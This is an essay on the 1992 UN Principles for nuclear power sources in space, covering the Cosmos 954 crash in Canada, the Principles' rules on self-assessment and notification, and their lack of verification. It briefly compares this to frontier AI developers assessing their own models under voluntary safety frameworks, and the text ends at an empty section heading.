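# The UN Principles on Nuclear Power Sources in Space as a Model for Voluntary AI Safety Rules

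## Nuclear power in space, soft law and verification

The UN General Assembly adopted the eleven Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space (the Principles) on 14 December 1992. They cover reactors and radioisotope generators, which both power spacecraft from nuclear material. A state that launches one should assess the safety of its own mission, publish the result before launch, and warn other states if the spacecraft fails and may fall back to Earth with its fuel. None of this is legally binding, and the Principles give no other state or UN body the right to inspect the spacecraft or audit the assessment. Six decades of nuclear missions, some of which failed, offer evidence on whether rules can make a dangerous technology safer when nobody has the right to check compliance. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because the companies that build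 the most capable AI systems judge the safety of their own work, largely under rules they accepted voluntarily.

### How the two power sources work

Most satellites run on sunlight. In Earth orbit, batteries power them through eclipses, which usually last 45 minutes or less. But sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun, so a panel near Jupiter, about five times as far out as the Earth, collects less than a twenty-fifth of the power. On the Moon, the night lasts two weeks and the surface cools to about 100 kelvin, which disables unheated spacecraft. The Soviet Union had a different reason to use nuclear power on its ocean-surveillance radar satellites, which orbited the Earth so low that air drag ruled out solar panels, as the Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026) explains.

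A radioisotope generator runs on heat from the decay of a radioactive material, usually plutonium-238, rather than on a chain reaction. Thermocouples, devices that produce a voltage when one side is hotter than the other, turn some of that heat into electricity, according to the US Department of Energy. The current American model has no moving parts and delivers about 110 watts at launch, according to NASA (2024). Generators of this type convert only about 5 per cent of their heat, so producing 110 watts of electricity takes roughly two kilowatts of heat. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of 87.7 years, so after ten years in flight the fuel still gives about 92 per cent of its original heat. The generator cannot be switched off, and it is already at its most radioactive on the launch pad.

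A space reactor splits uranium-235 nuclei. Each split releases neutrons that split more nuclei, and control rods or neutron reflectors keep the rate steady. The reactors that have flown produced up to five kilowatts of electricity, and current designs range from ten kilowatts to a megawatt. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive. The magazine Aerospace America reported that the core of Kilopower, an American reactor design, holds fewer than 5 curies (a unit of radioactivity) before launch, less than a typical plutonium generator. Once the reactor runs, highly radioactive fragments of split nuclei build up in the core.

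A generator can therefore contaminate the ground from launch onward, whereas a reactor becomes a serious radiological hazard only after it has operated. The exception is a reactor that starts by accident, for example because a failed rocket drops it into the sea and water floods the core.

### How an accident reaches people

Alexander Gilbert, who handles regulation for the space-nuclear company Zeno Power, reviewed the record in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 113* (2025). He counted 84 known missions carrying nuclear sources, about half of them with reactors, and at least 14 major anomalies or accidents. He calls this rate, one mission in six, surprisingly high.

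Several of those accidents began with a failed launch. In 1964 an American navigation satellite, Transit-5BN-3, fell back after an aborted launch, and its generator burned up as designed, dispersing and diluting its plutonium fuel in the upper atmosphere. American engineers then began building generators to stay intact. When the weather satellite Nimbus B-1 was lost at launch in 1968, its generator sank in one piece off the American coast. A team recovered it from the seabed, and its fuel was reused on Nimbus III. A failed Soviet launch in 1973 dropped reactor fuel into the Pacific north of Japan. That reactor had presumably never run, so its fuel would have been far less dangerous than that of a used core.

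A spacecraft can also come down after a safe launch. A generator meant for the Moon re-entered with the Apollo 13 lunar module in 1970 and lies some 6,000 metres down in the Tonga Trench, where American monitoring has found no major release. The Soviet reactor satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, and the reactor of Cosmos 1402 came down over the South Atlantic in 1983. Gilbert writes that such incidents have so far posed no significant threat to public health because of their type and location. The location was partly luck, since two of these three re-entries ended over water, roughly what chance would predict on a planet that is mostly ocean.

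Damage in orbit could also bring radioactive material back to Earth, but more slowly. Soviet controllers moved most of their used reactors into disposal orbits, mostly above 900 kilometres, where they can circle for hundreds or thousands of years while the fission products decay. The Outer Space Institute describes how an energetic collision might throw radioactive fragments onto elongated orbits that dip into the upper atmosphere, so that they return much sooner than the intact reactor would have. In 2009 a working Iridium satellite hit Cosmos 2251, a dead satellite with no nuclear source, in an orbital region that holds dozens of old reactors. The crash made more than 2,000 pieces of debris. Gilbert thinks debris from a wrecked nuclear satellite is unlikely to endanger anyone on the ground. This is compatible with the Institute's account, which explains how fragments could return but not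 how likely that is. Neither source gives a probability.

"Major anomalies or accidents" is a broad class that includes both a generator recovered intact from the sea and a reactor that scattered debris across Canada. Some of the 84 spacecraft carried only small radioactive heaters and generated no nuclear electricity. The count is also not final, because 43 of the 84 sources were in disposal orbits around the Earth by late 2023 and the last stage of their risk still lies ahead. Of the rest, 21 were on the Moon, Mars or Titan, 13 had come back to Earth, five were leaving the solar system and two had been destroyed in the atmospheres of giant planets.

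### Who makes the rules

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which the General Assembly created in 1958, is the forum for these matters. It had 104 member states in mid-2025, according to the National Space Society's *Key Themes from the 68th Session of COPUOS* (2025). It works by consensus, so one member can hold up a text. A legal subcommittee and a scientific and technical subcommittee do much of the drafting. The technical subcommittee has a working group on nuclear power sources, for which the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) set aside one hour during the main committee's June 2026 session, according to UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026). COPUOS has no inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material on the ground, but Gilbert points out that no space body has comparable authority.

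The Principles rest on treaties that, unlike the Principles themselves, bind the states that joined them. The United Nations (2002) prints the treaties and the Principles together, and three of the treaties' rules are relevant here.

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. A state is therefore responsible for a reactor even if a private company launched it.

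Article VII of the treaty and the Liability Convention of 1972 go further on liability. A launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground even if it was not at fault, but it must pay for damage to another spacecraft in orbit only if it was. For this purpose, "launching state" covers any state that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility, so several states may owe compensation for one satellite. In most of the Principles, the term means only the state with jurisdiction and control over the spacecraft, which is responsible for ensuring that a safety assessment is done. Liability gives governments a reason to take care, but it applies only after harm has occurred, and even then it is weak. If diplomacy fails, either side can call for a claims commission, but the commission's award is final and binding only if both sides have agreed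 that it should be.

Under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, states agree to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Each state decides what is feasible. The International Institute of Space Law's *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* (2026) treats this as a duty of transparency more than a strict reporting regime, and finds that states have made slightly more than sixty submissions under it, about one for each year of spaceflight. These include safety assessments of nuclear power sources but rarely cover military missions. Governments disclose more than this count suggests, because many prefer to use their own websites and press releases. Still, the shortage of military submissions matters a great deal here, because most of the reactors that have flown served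 Soviet military purposes.

### Soft law and checking are separate matters

Soft law means agreed rules that are not legally binding. It includes the Principles and the Safety Framework, the technical guidance that COPUOS and the IAEA produced in 2009, which UNOOSA's *Nuclear Power Sources* describes as voluntary. Chernykh (2017), in *Soft Law Realisation in the Context of Principles Relevant to the Use*, argues that such rules can still change conduct, mainly through peer pressure and through national legislation that turns an international recommendation into a domestic duty. Such legislation can make a soft rule binding on a company that no treaty reaches directly. Chernykh also notes that vague wording is a persistent weakness because it lets a state easily justify falling short.

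The non-binding form of the Principles does not by itself explain their lack of inspections, because whether a rule is binding and whether anyone can check compliance are separate choices. Treaties often include verification measures, as Cesari (2023) observes in *Éthique et responsabilité dans l'exploration spatiale*, but the Outer Space Treaty has no mechanism to verify its binding ban on nuclear weapons in orbit (Article IV). Article XII opens each member's stations on the Moon to representatives of the others, on a basis of reciprocity, but there is no such right for a launch pad in Florida or Kazakhstan. A treaty version of the Principles might therefore have been just as closed to inspection, and governments could invite inspectors even under a non-binding text.

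Self-assessment, transparency, notification and verification are easy to confuse. When a space agency that is about to launch a plutonium generator estimates the chance that the generator will break open, it is making a self-assessment, which is a safety judgement by the party whose activity is in question or by a body that answers to it. It is still a self-assessment if a panel of officials from the same government reviews it. Transparency is publishing the analysis, which is valuable because it makes criticism possible, though the critics still have to work from the agency's own numbers. Notification is telling the countries under the flight path that the satellite is coming down. Verification requires someone to check the agency's claims with evidence that the agency does not control.

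### What a check could establish

Verification includes establishing whether the activity is taking place at all. Radar can show that a satellite is in orbit, but a nuclear source on board is harder to detect. The Outer Space Institute suggests checking for the presence and amount of nuclear material before launch, and considers a verification regime possible if governments want one. In 1988 the Soviet Union proposed permanent inspectors at every launch site, but to look for weapons rather than unsafe reactors. Physical evidence occasionally emerges without inspections. More than a year after Cosmos 1402 re-entered the atmosphere, researchers measured about 44 kilograms of excess uranium-235 in the stratosphere.

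How hard it is to check compliance depends on the rule. Anyone with good tracking equipment can measure a disposal orbit. The reactor of Cosmos 1900, for example, ended up at about 716 kilometres instead of the planned 1,000. A rule that a reactor must stay off until it reaches orbit would be harder to check from the ground. Under the Principles, states should also use nuclear power only where other sources would not work "in a reasonable way", and no instrument can measure whether that is so.

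Then there is the soundness of the safety assessment. The usual method is probabilistic risk analysis, which lists the possible accidents, multiplies the probability of each by its consequences, and adds up the results:

risk = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … + pₙCₙ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency puts the chance of a ruptured generator at 1 in 1,000 and the consequence at ten deaths. The expected toll is 0.01 deaths. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected toll is ten times higher, but an inspector who opened the payload would find the same plutonium. Experience would not quickly show which estimate was right, either. Over 84 missions, the chance of no rupture would be 43 per cent at the higher risk and 92 per cent at the lower, so a clean record is reasonably consistent with both. The calculation also leaves out any accident the analysts did not think of. Checking whether the analysis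 is sound requires the design, the test data, the models and people outside the agency who are competent to redo the work, none of which access to the launch pad would provide.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now assess their own models in a way that resembles a launching state's self-assessment. Before releasing a model, a developer typically tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and compares the results with thresholds in its frontier safety framework, a document the company wrote and can revise. It then publishes a report, usually with the release. Outside testers often take part, mostly by invitation and with the access the company grants them. The biggest difference is that a rocket launch is hard to hide, whereas a developer can use a new model inside the company,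 a practice known as internal deployment, without anyone outside knowing that the model exists.

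## Cosmos 954: the reactor that fell on Canada in 1978

Cosmos 954 is the only nuclear-powered spacecraft known to have dropped dangerously radioactive debris on another country's land. The accident led to the first claim by one state against another for damage from a falling space object, and it started the negotiations that produced the Principles fourteen years later.

### A disposal system that failed

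The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977, two days after its twin, Cosmos 952. The pair used radar to find warships through cloud and darkness from about 240 kilometres up. Air drag soon brings down a satellite that low, so the reactor's safety depended on a single manoeuvre at the end of the mission. Controllers would detach the reactor section and fire a rocket to lift it to about 930 kilometres, where it would stay for more than 500 years. This description comes from *Status of Soviet RORSAT* (1977), a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) report on these radar ocean reconnaissance satellites (RORSATs). The CIA's analysts also believed that a failsafe would start the manoeuvre automatically if necessary.

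Charles Sheldon, an American specialist on Soviet satellites, said in *Cosmos 954*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report broadcast the day after the crash, that the manoeuvre had worked on all fifteen earlier flights of the kind. That record is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because a manoeuvre that failed one time in ten would still have about a one-in-five chance of succeeding fifteen times in a row.

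On 26 December controllers raised Cosmos 952 to a higher orbit as usual. A few days later, according to the programme, they sent Cosmos 954 the same command, but it did not work. On 6 January 1978 the satellite began to tumble. This ruled out another attempt, because a rocket fired from a tumbling satellite may push it in any direction.

The cause of the failure remains uncertain. The CIA's *Cosmos 954* (1978) says that the satellite might have run out of the gas that kept it steady or lost pressure in a collision, which was the Soviet explanation. A CIA memorandum written a day earlier, *COSMOS 954, Crash of a RORSAT* (1978), says that Moscow probably devised the collision story to save face.

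### Who knew before the crash

American trackers noticed in December that the satellite was losing height. In January President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, called in the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, whose reply two days later only partly reassured him. On 17 January Brzezinski asked again, mainly about the risk of a nuclear explosion, and the Soviets insisted there was none. The next day Washington secretly told its NATO allies. It also warned Japan, Australia and New Zealand, but not Spain or South Korea, which resented the omission, according to the CIA's *Reaction to the Cosmos 954 Accident* (1978). The American public heard nothing until the satellite was down. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a former National Security Council official, defended the silence as a way to avoid panic.

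Tracking gave the Americans a good idea of when the satellite would fall but not where. On 17 January they expected re-entry on or about 23 January, according to the CIA's *Status Report on Soviet RORSAT* (1978). That forecast was a day, or about sixteen orbits, too early. Their later forecast of about 6:50 a.m. Eastern time on 24 January was only three minutes off, but a satellite in low orbit travels some 1,400 kilometres in that time.

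The Soviet government knew what was on board and, as far as the Canadian record shows, gave Canada no warning. It may have told other governments. West German spokesmen at first said Washington and Moscow had informed them, and the Austrian chancellor said his embassy in Moscow had confirmed what he had already heard. The CIA also recorded radiological exercises by Soviet and other Warsaw Pact forces from 16 to 19 January, "possibly in preparation" for the re-entry.

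### What Moscow told Canada

Canada described its exchange with the Soviet Union in its Statement of Claim, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reprints in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). On 24 January a Canadian official asked the Soviet ambassador in Ottawa for urgent and precise answers about the reactor. Later that day the ambassador replied that some parts might have come down near the Aleutian Islands, well west of Canada, and that any contamination would be local and insignificant. He said the reactor's design ensured its complete destruction on re-entry. He also offered to send specialists, but Canada wanted the answers first and never took up the offer.

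Canadian officials repeated their questions on 27 January and in written notes in February and April. Moscow sent some information on 21 March, including that the reactor used enriched uranium and had a beryllium reflector, and sent more on 31 May. Canada acknowledged that the May note helped it decide what to do next, but the main search had ended more than a month earlier.

In the meantime, outsiders had to guess what fuel the reactor used, which the Soviet government could have told them in a day. The day after the crash, the CIA's *RORSAT Enters in Canada* (1978) identified the reactor as probably a Romashka, a known Soviet design with 49 kilograms of uranium-235 in carbide fuel discs, and warned that an intact disc would be lethal within ten feet. The CIA was wrong about the fuel. Within months, laboratory simulations and tests on recovered debris showed that it was an alloy of uranium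 with about 10 per cent molybdenum, according to *Morning light cleanup and recovery operation* (1978), a report from the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California.

### Operation Morning Light

On 25 January American television reported that the satellite had burned up harmlessly and that survey crews had found no trace of it. Searchers found the first charred object late the next day, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Operation Morning Light*. The Canadian armed forces and the Atomic Energy Control Board ran the search with American help. It covered more than 124,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Greece, and took more than 4,500 flying hours. Aircraft with radiation detectors found the hot spots, and teams then searched the ground and the ice with hand-held instruments. The main phase ended on 20 April as the ice broke up, and a second phase lasted until 15 October.

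The teams collected about 100 radioactive objects, from particles to large pipes, with readings of 1 to 200 roentgens an hour, according to a Nevada National Security Sites fact sheet (NNSS, 2023). At 200 roentgens an hour, two or three hours of whole-body exposure would often be fatal, though a small fragment strongly irradiates only what is very close to it. The most radioactive piece was a flake about the size of a nickel.

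Sources disagree widely about how much of the reactor the teams recovered. *COSMOS 954*, a Health Canada page, puts it at about 0.1 per cent of the power source, whereas the NNSS fact sheet gives more than 90 per cent of the radioactive material. The Canadian figure is far more plausible. The NNSS fact sheet itself states that nobody could collect the fine fission products left by the core as it broke up. *Atmospheric burnup of the cosmos-954 reactor* (Krey, Leifer and colleagues, 1979) reports that balloon sampling found enriched uranium in the high polar stratosphere, in amounts consistent with partial burn-up. The Soviet assurance was therefore largely right about the core, most of which dispersed, but wrong about complete destruction, since the pieces that survived included fragments that could kill.

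Canadian and American experts judged the remaining health hazard minimal, but the outcome depended heavily on where the debris fell. Time's *Cosmos 954* reported that, according to American scientists, the satellite would have come down near New York one orbit later. Richard Pollock of Critical Mass, a consumer group, estimated that hitting a city would have caused about 40 deaths and as many as 400 later cancers. His estimate was crude because he scaled down a study of power stations by the amount of uranium, while the radioactivity of a used core depends mostly on how much power it produced and how recently it ran.

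### The claim and the settlement

Under the Liability Convention, governments claim compensation from one another through diplomatic channels. A state may claim for its own losses or for those of its nationals. If the nationals' own government does not claim, the state where the damage occurred may do so, according to LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*. The claimant normally has one year from the damage to file. The two sides then have a year to negotiate before either can call for a claims commission, which has one member from each side and a jointly chosen chair.

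Canada dated its claim 23 January 1979, one day before the time limit expired. The operation had cost it almost C$14 million, but it asked for only C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982), a legal analysis of the case, explains that Canada left out wages and equipment it would have paid for anyway, American costs of about three million dollars, and interest. Canada based the claim mainly on the convention's no-fault rule for damage on the ground. It argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, that this counted as damage to property, and that it had a duty to limit the harm by cleaning up. It also invoked Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty and claimed a violation of its sovereignty.

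Talks began only in February 1980 and took three sessions. On 2 April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and roughly a fifth of what Canada had spent. The protocol's three short articles do not mention the convention, admit liability or explain the sum.

Commentators disagree on whether the convention has ever been used. LegaCarta counts Cosmos 954 as its only application up to 2005, while *The “Liability Convention” in a Clash with Practice* treats the bilateral deal as evidence that it was not really applied. Canada invoked the convention and negotiated directly with the Soviet Union, which is the first step the convention prescribes. The two governments settled before the second step, a claims commission, although Canada had reserved the right to claim its costs if one were set up.

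Their reasons can only be inferred. A commission could not have forced Moscow to pay without its consent, and Canada might have lost the argument that a clean-up counts as "damage". The Soviet government avoided a formal finding of liability and a hearing on the design of a military satellite. According to Schwartz and Berlin, it may already have suspected that the search was partly an intelligence operation, though they found no sign that espionage accounted for a substantial part of the bill.

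The dispute over clean-up costs is important because nobody was hurt and the land had little market value. The convention defines damage as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property. The lawyer Peter Haanappel argued that Canada had spent its money to prevent future harm, which the convention did not cover. Schwartz and Berlin replied with the case of a homeowner who digs a trench to stop an approaching fire. They wrote that it would be perverse to compensate people who wait until the house is on fire but not people who act in time. They also thought that contaminated land was already damaged property. Their argument is persuasive, but no tribunal has ruled on it, or on Canada's claim that the mere entry of the debris was a wrong in itself, which Schwartz and Berlin considered extremely weak.

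### An American failure in 1964

The United States had once relied on burn-up too. In April 1964, the SNAP-9A generator burned up with Transit-5BN-3 and released about 17,000 curies of plutonium-238, roughly a kilogram, high over the Indian Ocean. This roughly tripled the amount of that isotope in the environment, which until then had come mostly from nuclear weapons tests. The particles took years to settle.

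American engineers designed later generators to stay intact. They replaced plutonium metal with a heat-resistant oxide, sealed it in strong metal capsules and surrounded it with graphite that could withstand re-entry. The Nimbus B-1 generator was recovered intact from the sea in 1968, early evidence that the new design worked.

No international rule required any of this. The United States had caused the release, its scientists could measure the plutonium in the stratosphere, and its engineers had a remedy that let them keep using the technology. Under those conditions, a state can make large safety gains on its own. The timing probably also helped, since the 1963 test ban treaty had just made fallout a diplomatic issue, though this is an inference.

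The Soviet programme did not share these gains and still relied on burn-up in 1978. This was not necessarily a failure to learn, because a used reactor core that lands intact is far more dangerous to approach than an intact generator. After Cosmos 954, Soviet engineers still relied on burn-up but added a backup that pushed the core out of the reactor so that it would disperse more completely. Each country changed its design only after an accident had spread radioactive material beyond its borders.

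### From the accident to the UN

According to the CIA, Cosmos 954 also broke an apparent gentlemen's agreement at COPUOS not to raise the superpowers' military space programmes. Sweden's foreign minister complained that no rule banned reactors in space or obliged a state to warn countries under a falling satellite. Carter called for a ban on nuclear-powered satellites, and Canada planned to propose a nuclear-free zone near the Earth. Japan considered raising the issue of military satellites in general, but dropped the idea after others persuaded it that its own security partly depended on them. The discussion therefore narrowed to nuclear safety and largely left out the secrecy of the missions.

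In February 1978 Canada and eight other countries proposed a working group of experts (Rossi y Costa, 1998, *Legal Control of the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space*). Most delegations supported the proposal, but the Soviet Union opposed it. Since COPUOS works by consensus, the Soviet Union must have given way at some point. That November the General Assembly asked launching states to inform the countries concerned if a nuclear-powered spacecraft malfunctioned and might bring radioactive material back to Earth. The working group first met in 1979, with a mandate limited to technical matters and safety measures, although Canada had wanted a parallel study of the law.

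The accident also contributed to two binding treaties of 1986, the conventions on early notification of a nuclear accident and on assistance after one. The Chernobyl explosion that April was their immediate cause, but Gilbert, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, calls Cosmos 954 "a contributing factor". Under the assistance convention, a state can ask other members or the IAEA for help, and those it asks must promptly say whether they can give it. The notification convention covers reactors wherever they are, as well as radioisotope generators on spacecraft. It legally requires members to report accidents that could matter to another country's radiological safety, but the state that had the accident still judges first whether it is that serious.

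## What the 1992 Principles require and how they were agreed

The UN General Assembly's *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* (1992) came out of fourteen years of talks after Cosmos 954. Christol's *Introductory Note* (1993) explains that much of that time was spent on Principle 3, which contains the technical safety rules. The Principles cover a mission from the decision to use nuclear power to paying for cleanup after an accident, and the launching state judges its own compliance at almost every step.

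The preamble limits the Principles to nuclear power sources that generate electricity for purposes other than propulsion and that broadly resemble those in use in 1992. Principle 1 requires states to follow existing international law, including the Outer Space Treaty.

### Safety rules for the hardware

Principle 3 begins by restricting nuclear power to missions that other energy sources could not power "in a reasonable way". The state planning the mission decides what is reasonable. *A Technical Review of the U.N. Principles* (Bennett, 1995) reports that American experts wanted to replace this restriction with a sentence that based the choice on technical merit, with due regard for safety. Other delegations refused the change. It would have removed the presumption against nuclear power, although Bennett, a former official of the American space nuclear programme, thought it modest.

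The design should also confine radiation exposure from an accident to a limited area and keep any individual's dose to 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, less than half of what the average person receives from natural sources. Up to 5 mSv is acceptable in some years if the person's lifetime average stays within 1 mSv a year. These limits do not apply to "low-probability accidents with potentially serious radiological consequences". The design should make such accidents extremely unlikely, but Principle 3 gives no figure for how unlikely, or for what counts as "low-probability".

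This exception matters more than the limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts expect a generator that hits rock to expose someone nearby to 50 mSv, and put the chance of this at 1 in 10,000. The design complies if they class the accident as low-probability, but otherwise it fails because the dose is fifty times the limit. The analysts work for the launching state or its contractors, so the state that has to meet the limit also decides which accidents count towards it.

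Benko, Gruber and Schrogl (1993), in *The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*, read the rule as much stricter. They argue that 1 mSv is so low that it practically rules out reactors in low orbits, which another clause permits, because nobody can exclude an accident before the reactor reaches a safe height. They also see an advantage in limiting the consequences of an accident rather than prescribing a design, because engineers keep their design freedom and trade secrets, and victims have less to prove. This is a good argument for the form of the rule, but their strict reading gives too little weight to the exception, since a state that considered such an accident improbable could still fly the reactor.

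A reactor must use highly enriched uranium and stay off until it reaches its operating orbit or its path to another planet. Its design must also prevent an accidental start if the rocket explodes or the core lands in water. These rules rely on the fuel being only weakly radioactive before the reactor runs. *Potential Operating Orbits for Fission Electric Propulsion Systems Driven by the SAFE-400* gives the activity of highly enriched uranium as about 0.064 curies per kilogram, against 17,000 for plutonium-238. Benko and colleagues say the negotiators specified the fuel to prevent experiments with cheaper and more dangerous fuels. American experts objected that this also ruled out less enriched uranium.

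A radioisotope generator's casing must survive re-entry, and no radioactive material may scatter on impact, so that a recovery team can clear the area completely. American engineers had been working towards this since 1964, but Bennett considered the containment rule impossible to meet in full, because an analyst can always imagine a rock hard and sharp enough to break the casing. The Department of Energy's project office and the government's review panel disagreed about such cases during the safety review of Galileo, a Jupiter probe. Bennett also found that even an intact generator emits enough radiation to break the 1 mSv limit, so a device could satisfy the containment rule and still violate the dose rule.

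Finally, Principle 3 calls for defence in depth, which means that a further safeguard should work if the first one fails.

### How high is high enough

Principle 3 allows a reactor to operate on an interplanetary mission, in a "sufficiently high orbit", or in a lower orbit if the state afterwards moves it to a sufficiently high one. An orbit is high enough if the reactor will stay up until its fission products have decayed to roughly the activity of the actinides, the heavy elements such as uranium that make up the fuel. The principle does not specify a height.

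The SAFE-400, a 400-kilowatt reactor that NASA was developing in the early 2000s, shows how long a reactor's radioactivity takes to decay after use. At launch it would have contained about 10 curies of radioactivity, nearly all from uranium. Houts and colleagues calculated that if it ran at full power for a week, its radioactivity would fall below 100 curies within three years.

Radioactivity from longer operation takes longer to decay, because it includes a build-up of strontium-90 and caesium-137, whose half-lives are close to thirty years. A year at full power would leave roughly 2,000 curies of these two isotopes and their short-lived decay products. That amount must halve between seven and eight times to fall to the uranium's 10 curies, which takes about 225 years. After ten years of operation, the wait would be about 320 years. These rough estimates ignore less abundant isotopes, but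 they agree with the figure of about 300 years that American planners used in the 1980s.

How long an object stays in orbit depends mainly on its altitude, because the air thins rapidly with height. Houts and colleagues calculated lifetimes at 550 and 600 kilometres for a light, broad spacecraft, assuming the densest likely atmosphere. The Outer Space Institute expects the reactor of Cosmos 1900, stranded at 716 kilometres, to re-enter within the next century. The last row of the table below uses the CIA's estimate for the Soviet disposal orbit.

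| Height | Time until re-entry | Strontium-90 and caesium-137 remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 550 km | 20 months | 96% |
| 600 km | just over 9 years | about 80% |
| 716 km | probably under 100 years | about 10% or more |
| 930 km | over 500 years | less than 0.001% |

A spacecraft's shape and weight also affect how long it stays in orbit. One with three times as much mass for its frontal area would last more than ten years at 550 kilometres instead of 20 months. This supports Benko and colleagues' defence of a rule without a fixed height. They argue that a height safe for every design would rest on so many worst-case assumptions that the cost of reaching it would be hard to justify. The drawback of this flexibility is that the operator calculates both how long the reactor needs to stay in orbit and how long it will.

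The state should minimise the risk of collision and consider whether the pieces of a reactor destroyed in a collision would also stay in orbit long enough. In 1993 Britain told COPUOS that no adequate definition of a safe orbit existed, because nobody had properly dealt with space debris. Jasentuliyana (1993), in *An Assessment of the United Nations Principles*, reported substantial agreement with this view.

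A reactor that runs in a low orbit also needs a "highly reliable" system to move it out of that orbit. Jasentuliyana, then director of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, doubted that the phrase had much practical meaning, since people had thought the system on Cosmos 954 highly reliable until it failed.

### The safety assessment

Under Principle 4, the state with jurisdiction and control over the spacecraft should ensure that a "thorough and comprehensive" safety assessment is done before launch. The assessment should cover every relevant phase of the mission and every system involved, including the rocket, the radio links and the power source. The state should publish the results before the launch, with the approximate launch date if feasible, and tell the UN Secretary-General how other governments can obtain them.

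The Secretary-General passes this information on but does not evaluate the assessment, and neither does anyone else. The launching state does not have to seek an outside review or wait for comments, and no other government can stop the launch.

Principle 4 also does not specify how detailed the published results must be. Benko and colleagues stress that the state need not release the assessment itself, which could fill several volumes and reveal proprietary information. They had in mind a summary that a reader with general knowledge of space technology could follow. When several countries supply parts of a mission, each can send the launching state its experts' conclusions without the data. This makes cooperation easier, but even the launching state may then have to take part of its own assessment on trust, and outside critics will have still less information.

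The negotiators argued about which state should do this work. Developing countries that hoped to host foreign launches did not want to take responsibility for a sealed device that its owners would not let them handle. France replied that only the host state could authorise the launch, so the host should be responsible. Both sides could interpret the final wording, "jurisdiction and control", in their own favour.

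Another proposal called for a separate announcement, before launch, that a spacecraft carried a nuclear source. The negotiators abandoned it and relied on the safety assessment to serve its purpose, as Hoskova explains in *The Notification Principle in the 1992 NPS Resolution* (1993). If a government publishes no assessment, other countries may therefore not learn that the spacecraft carries a nuclear source.

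According to Jasentuliyana, the legal subcommittee discussed in 1993 what rights, if any, a government has when it disagrees with an assessment, but did not settle the question. Principle 10 leaves disputes to negotiation or other established peaceful procedures, and the launch does not have to wait for them.

### Warnings, tracking and clean-up

Principle 5 applies when a spacecraft malfunctions and its radioactive material may return to Earth. The launching state should inform the states concerned and the Secretary-General as soon as it knows of the malfunction, and send more frequent updates as re-entry approaches. A set format covers the type of power source, the probable form, amount and general radiological characteristics of the fuel, and the data needed to predict the path.

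A warning like this would have spared Canada much of the guesswork of January 1978. But Benko and colleagues call the list a bare minimum, because a state could comply without giving the fuel's chemical composition or the mass of the parts likely to come down, both of which help to predict how much will burn up. They also caution that even an hour before impact, the best forecast covers an area at least a thousand kilometres across. The warning is useful mainly to the many countries outside that area, which can stop preparing.

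The duty depends on what the launching state knows and how it judges the risk, a test that Hoskova calls subjective. Yet the voluntary Principles are more demanding in two respects than the binding 1986 convention on early notification. She finds that the convention leaves a state even more discretion and does not require it to provide the data needed to predict the orbit.

Once a state has given a warning, other states can ask it for more information. Under Principle 6, the state that gave the warning should answer promptly "as far as reasonably practicable", and it decides what is reasonably practicable.

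Principle 7 extends the duty to share information to every state with tracking stations, but only "upon the notification of an expected re-entry". In 1978 American trackers saw Cosmos 954 losing height weeks before it fell, but the Soviet Union gave Canada no warning. On the most natural reading, Principle 7 would not have required the United States to share its data until the Soviet Union had given notice. This gap matters most to countries that cannot track satellites themselves. Christol notes that developing countries raised this weakness during the talks.

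After a crash, the launching state should promptly offer help, and provide it if the affected state asks. Other states that are able to help should do so on request. Principle 9 restates the liability rules and adds that compensation includes the cost of search, recovery and clean-up, even when a third country does the work. Benko and colleagues trace this clause to a Soviet argument that Canada could have saved money by accepting Soviet experts instead of American ones. The clause also supports Canada's position that clean-up costs count as damage. It does not amend the Liability Convention, but a future claimant could cite it as evidence of what governments now understand by "damage".

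It leaves another problem unresolved. Any state that "procures" a launch is liable, but the treaties do not define the word, so it is debatable whether a government is liable when one of its companies buys a launch abroad. Christol (1993), in *Nuclear Power Sources (NPS) for Space Objects*, calls this a major failing.

### Why "shall" does not bind

Most of the Principles use the word "shall", which in a treaty usually marks a legal duty. But they were adopted as a General Assembly resolution, and on a subject like this the Assembly can only make recommendations. Principle 8 reflects this by making states responsible for ensuring that their national activities, including those of private companies, conform to the Outer Space Treaty and "the recommendations contained in these Principles".

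In 1991 the United States proposed replacing "shall" and "must" with "should" throughout the text. According to Bennett, the other delegations kept the stronger words, but American agencies acted as if the text said "should".

Some of the Principles' content binds states anyway, because it repeats treaty rules on responsibility and liability. Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, which is loosely worded, also gives some support for publishing the safety results. The dose limit, the orbit rule and the containment standard have no treaty basis.

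Terekhov, a senior UN lawyer writing in a personal capacity, nevertheless saw "strong political and moral force" in a text that COPUOS had agreed by consensus and the Assembly had adopted without a vote (*Review and Revision of the Principles*, 1993). Hoskova goes a little further and suggests that such a resolution may express a shared legal conviction, one of the elements of customary international law. This is hard to accept for the technical rules, because the United States, one of only two countries with long experience of nuclear power in space, openly rejected several of them.

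### The agreement of 1981 and its collapse

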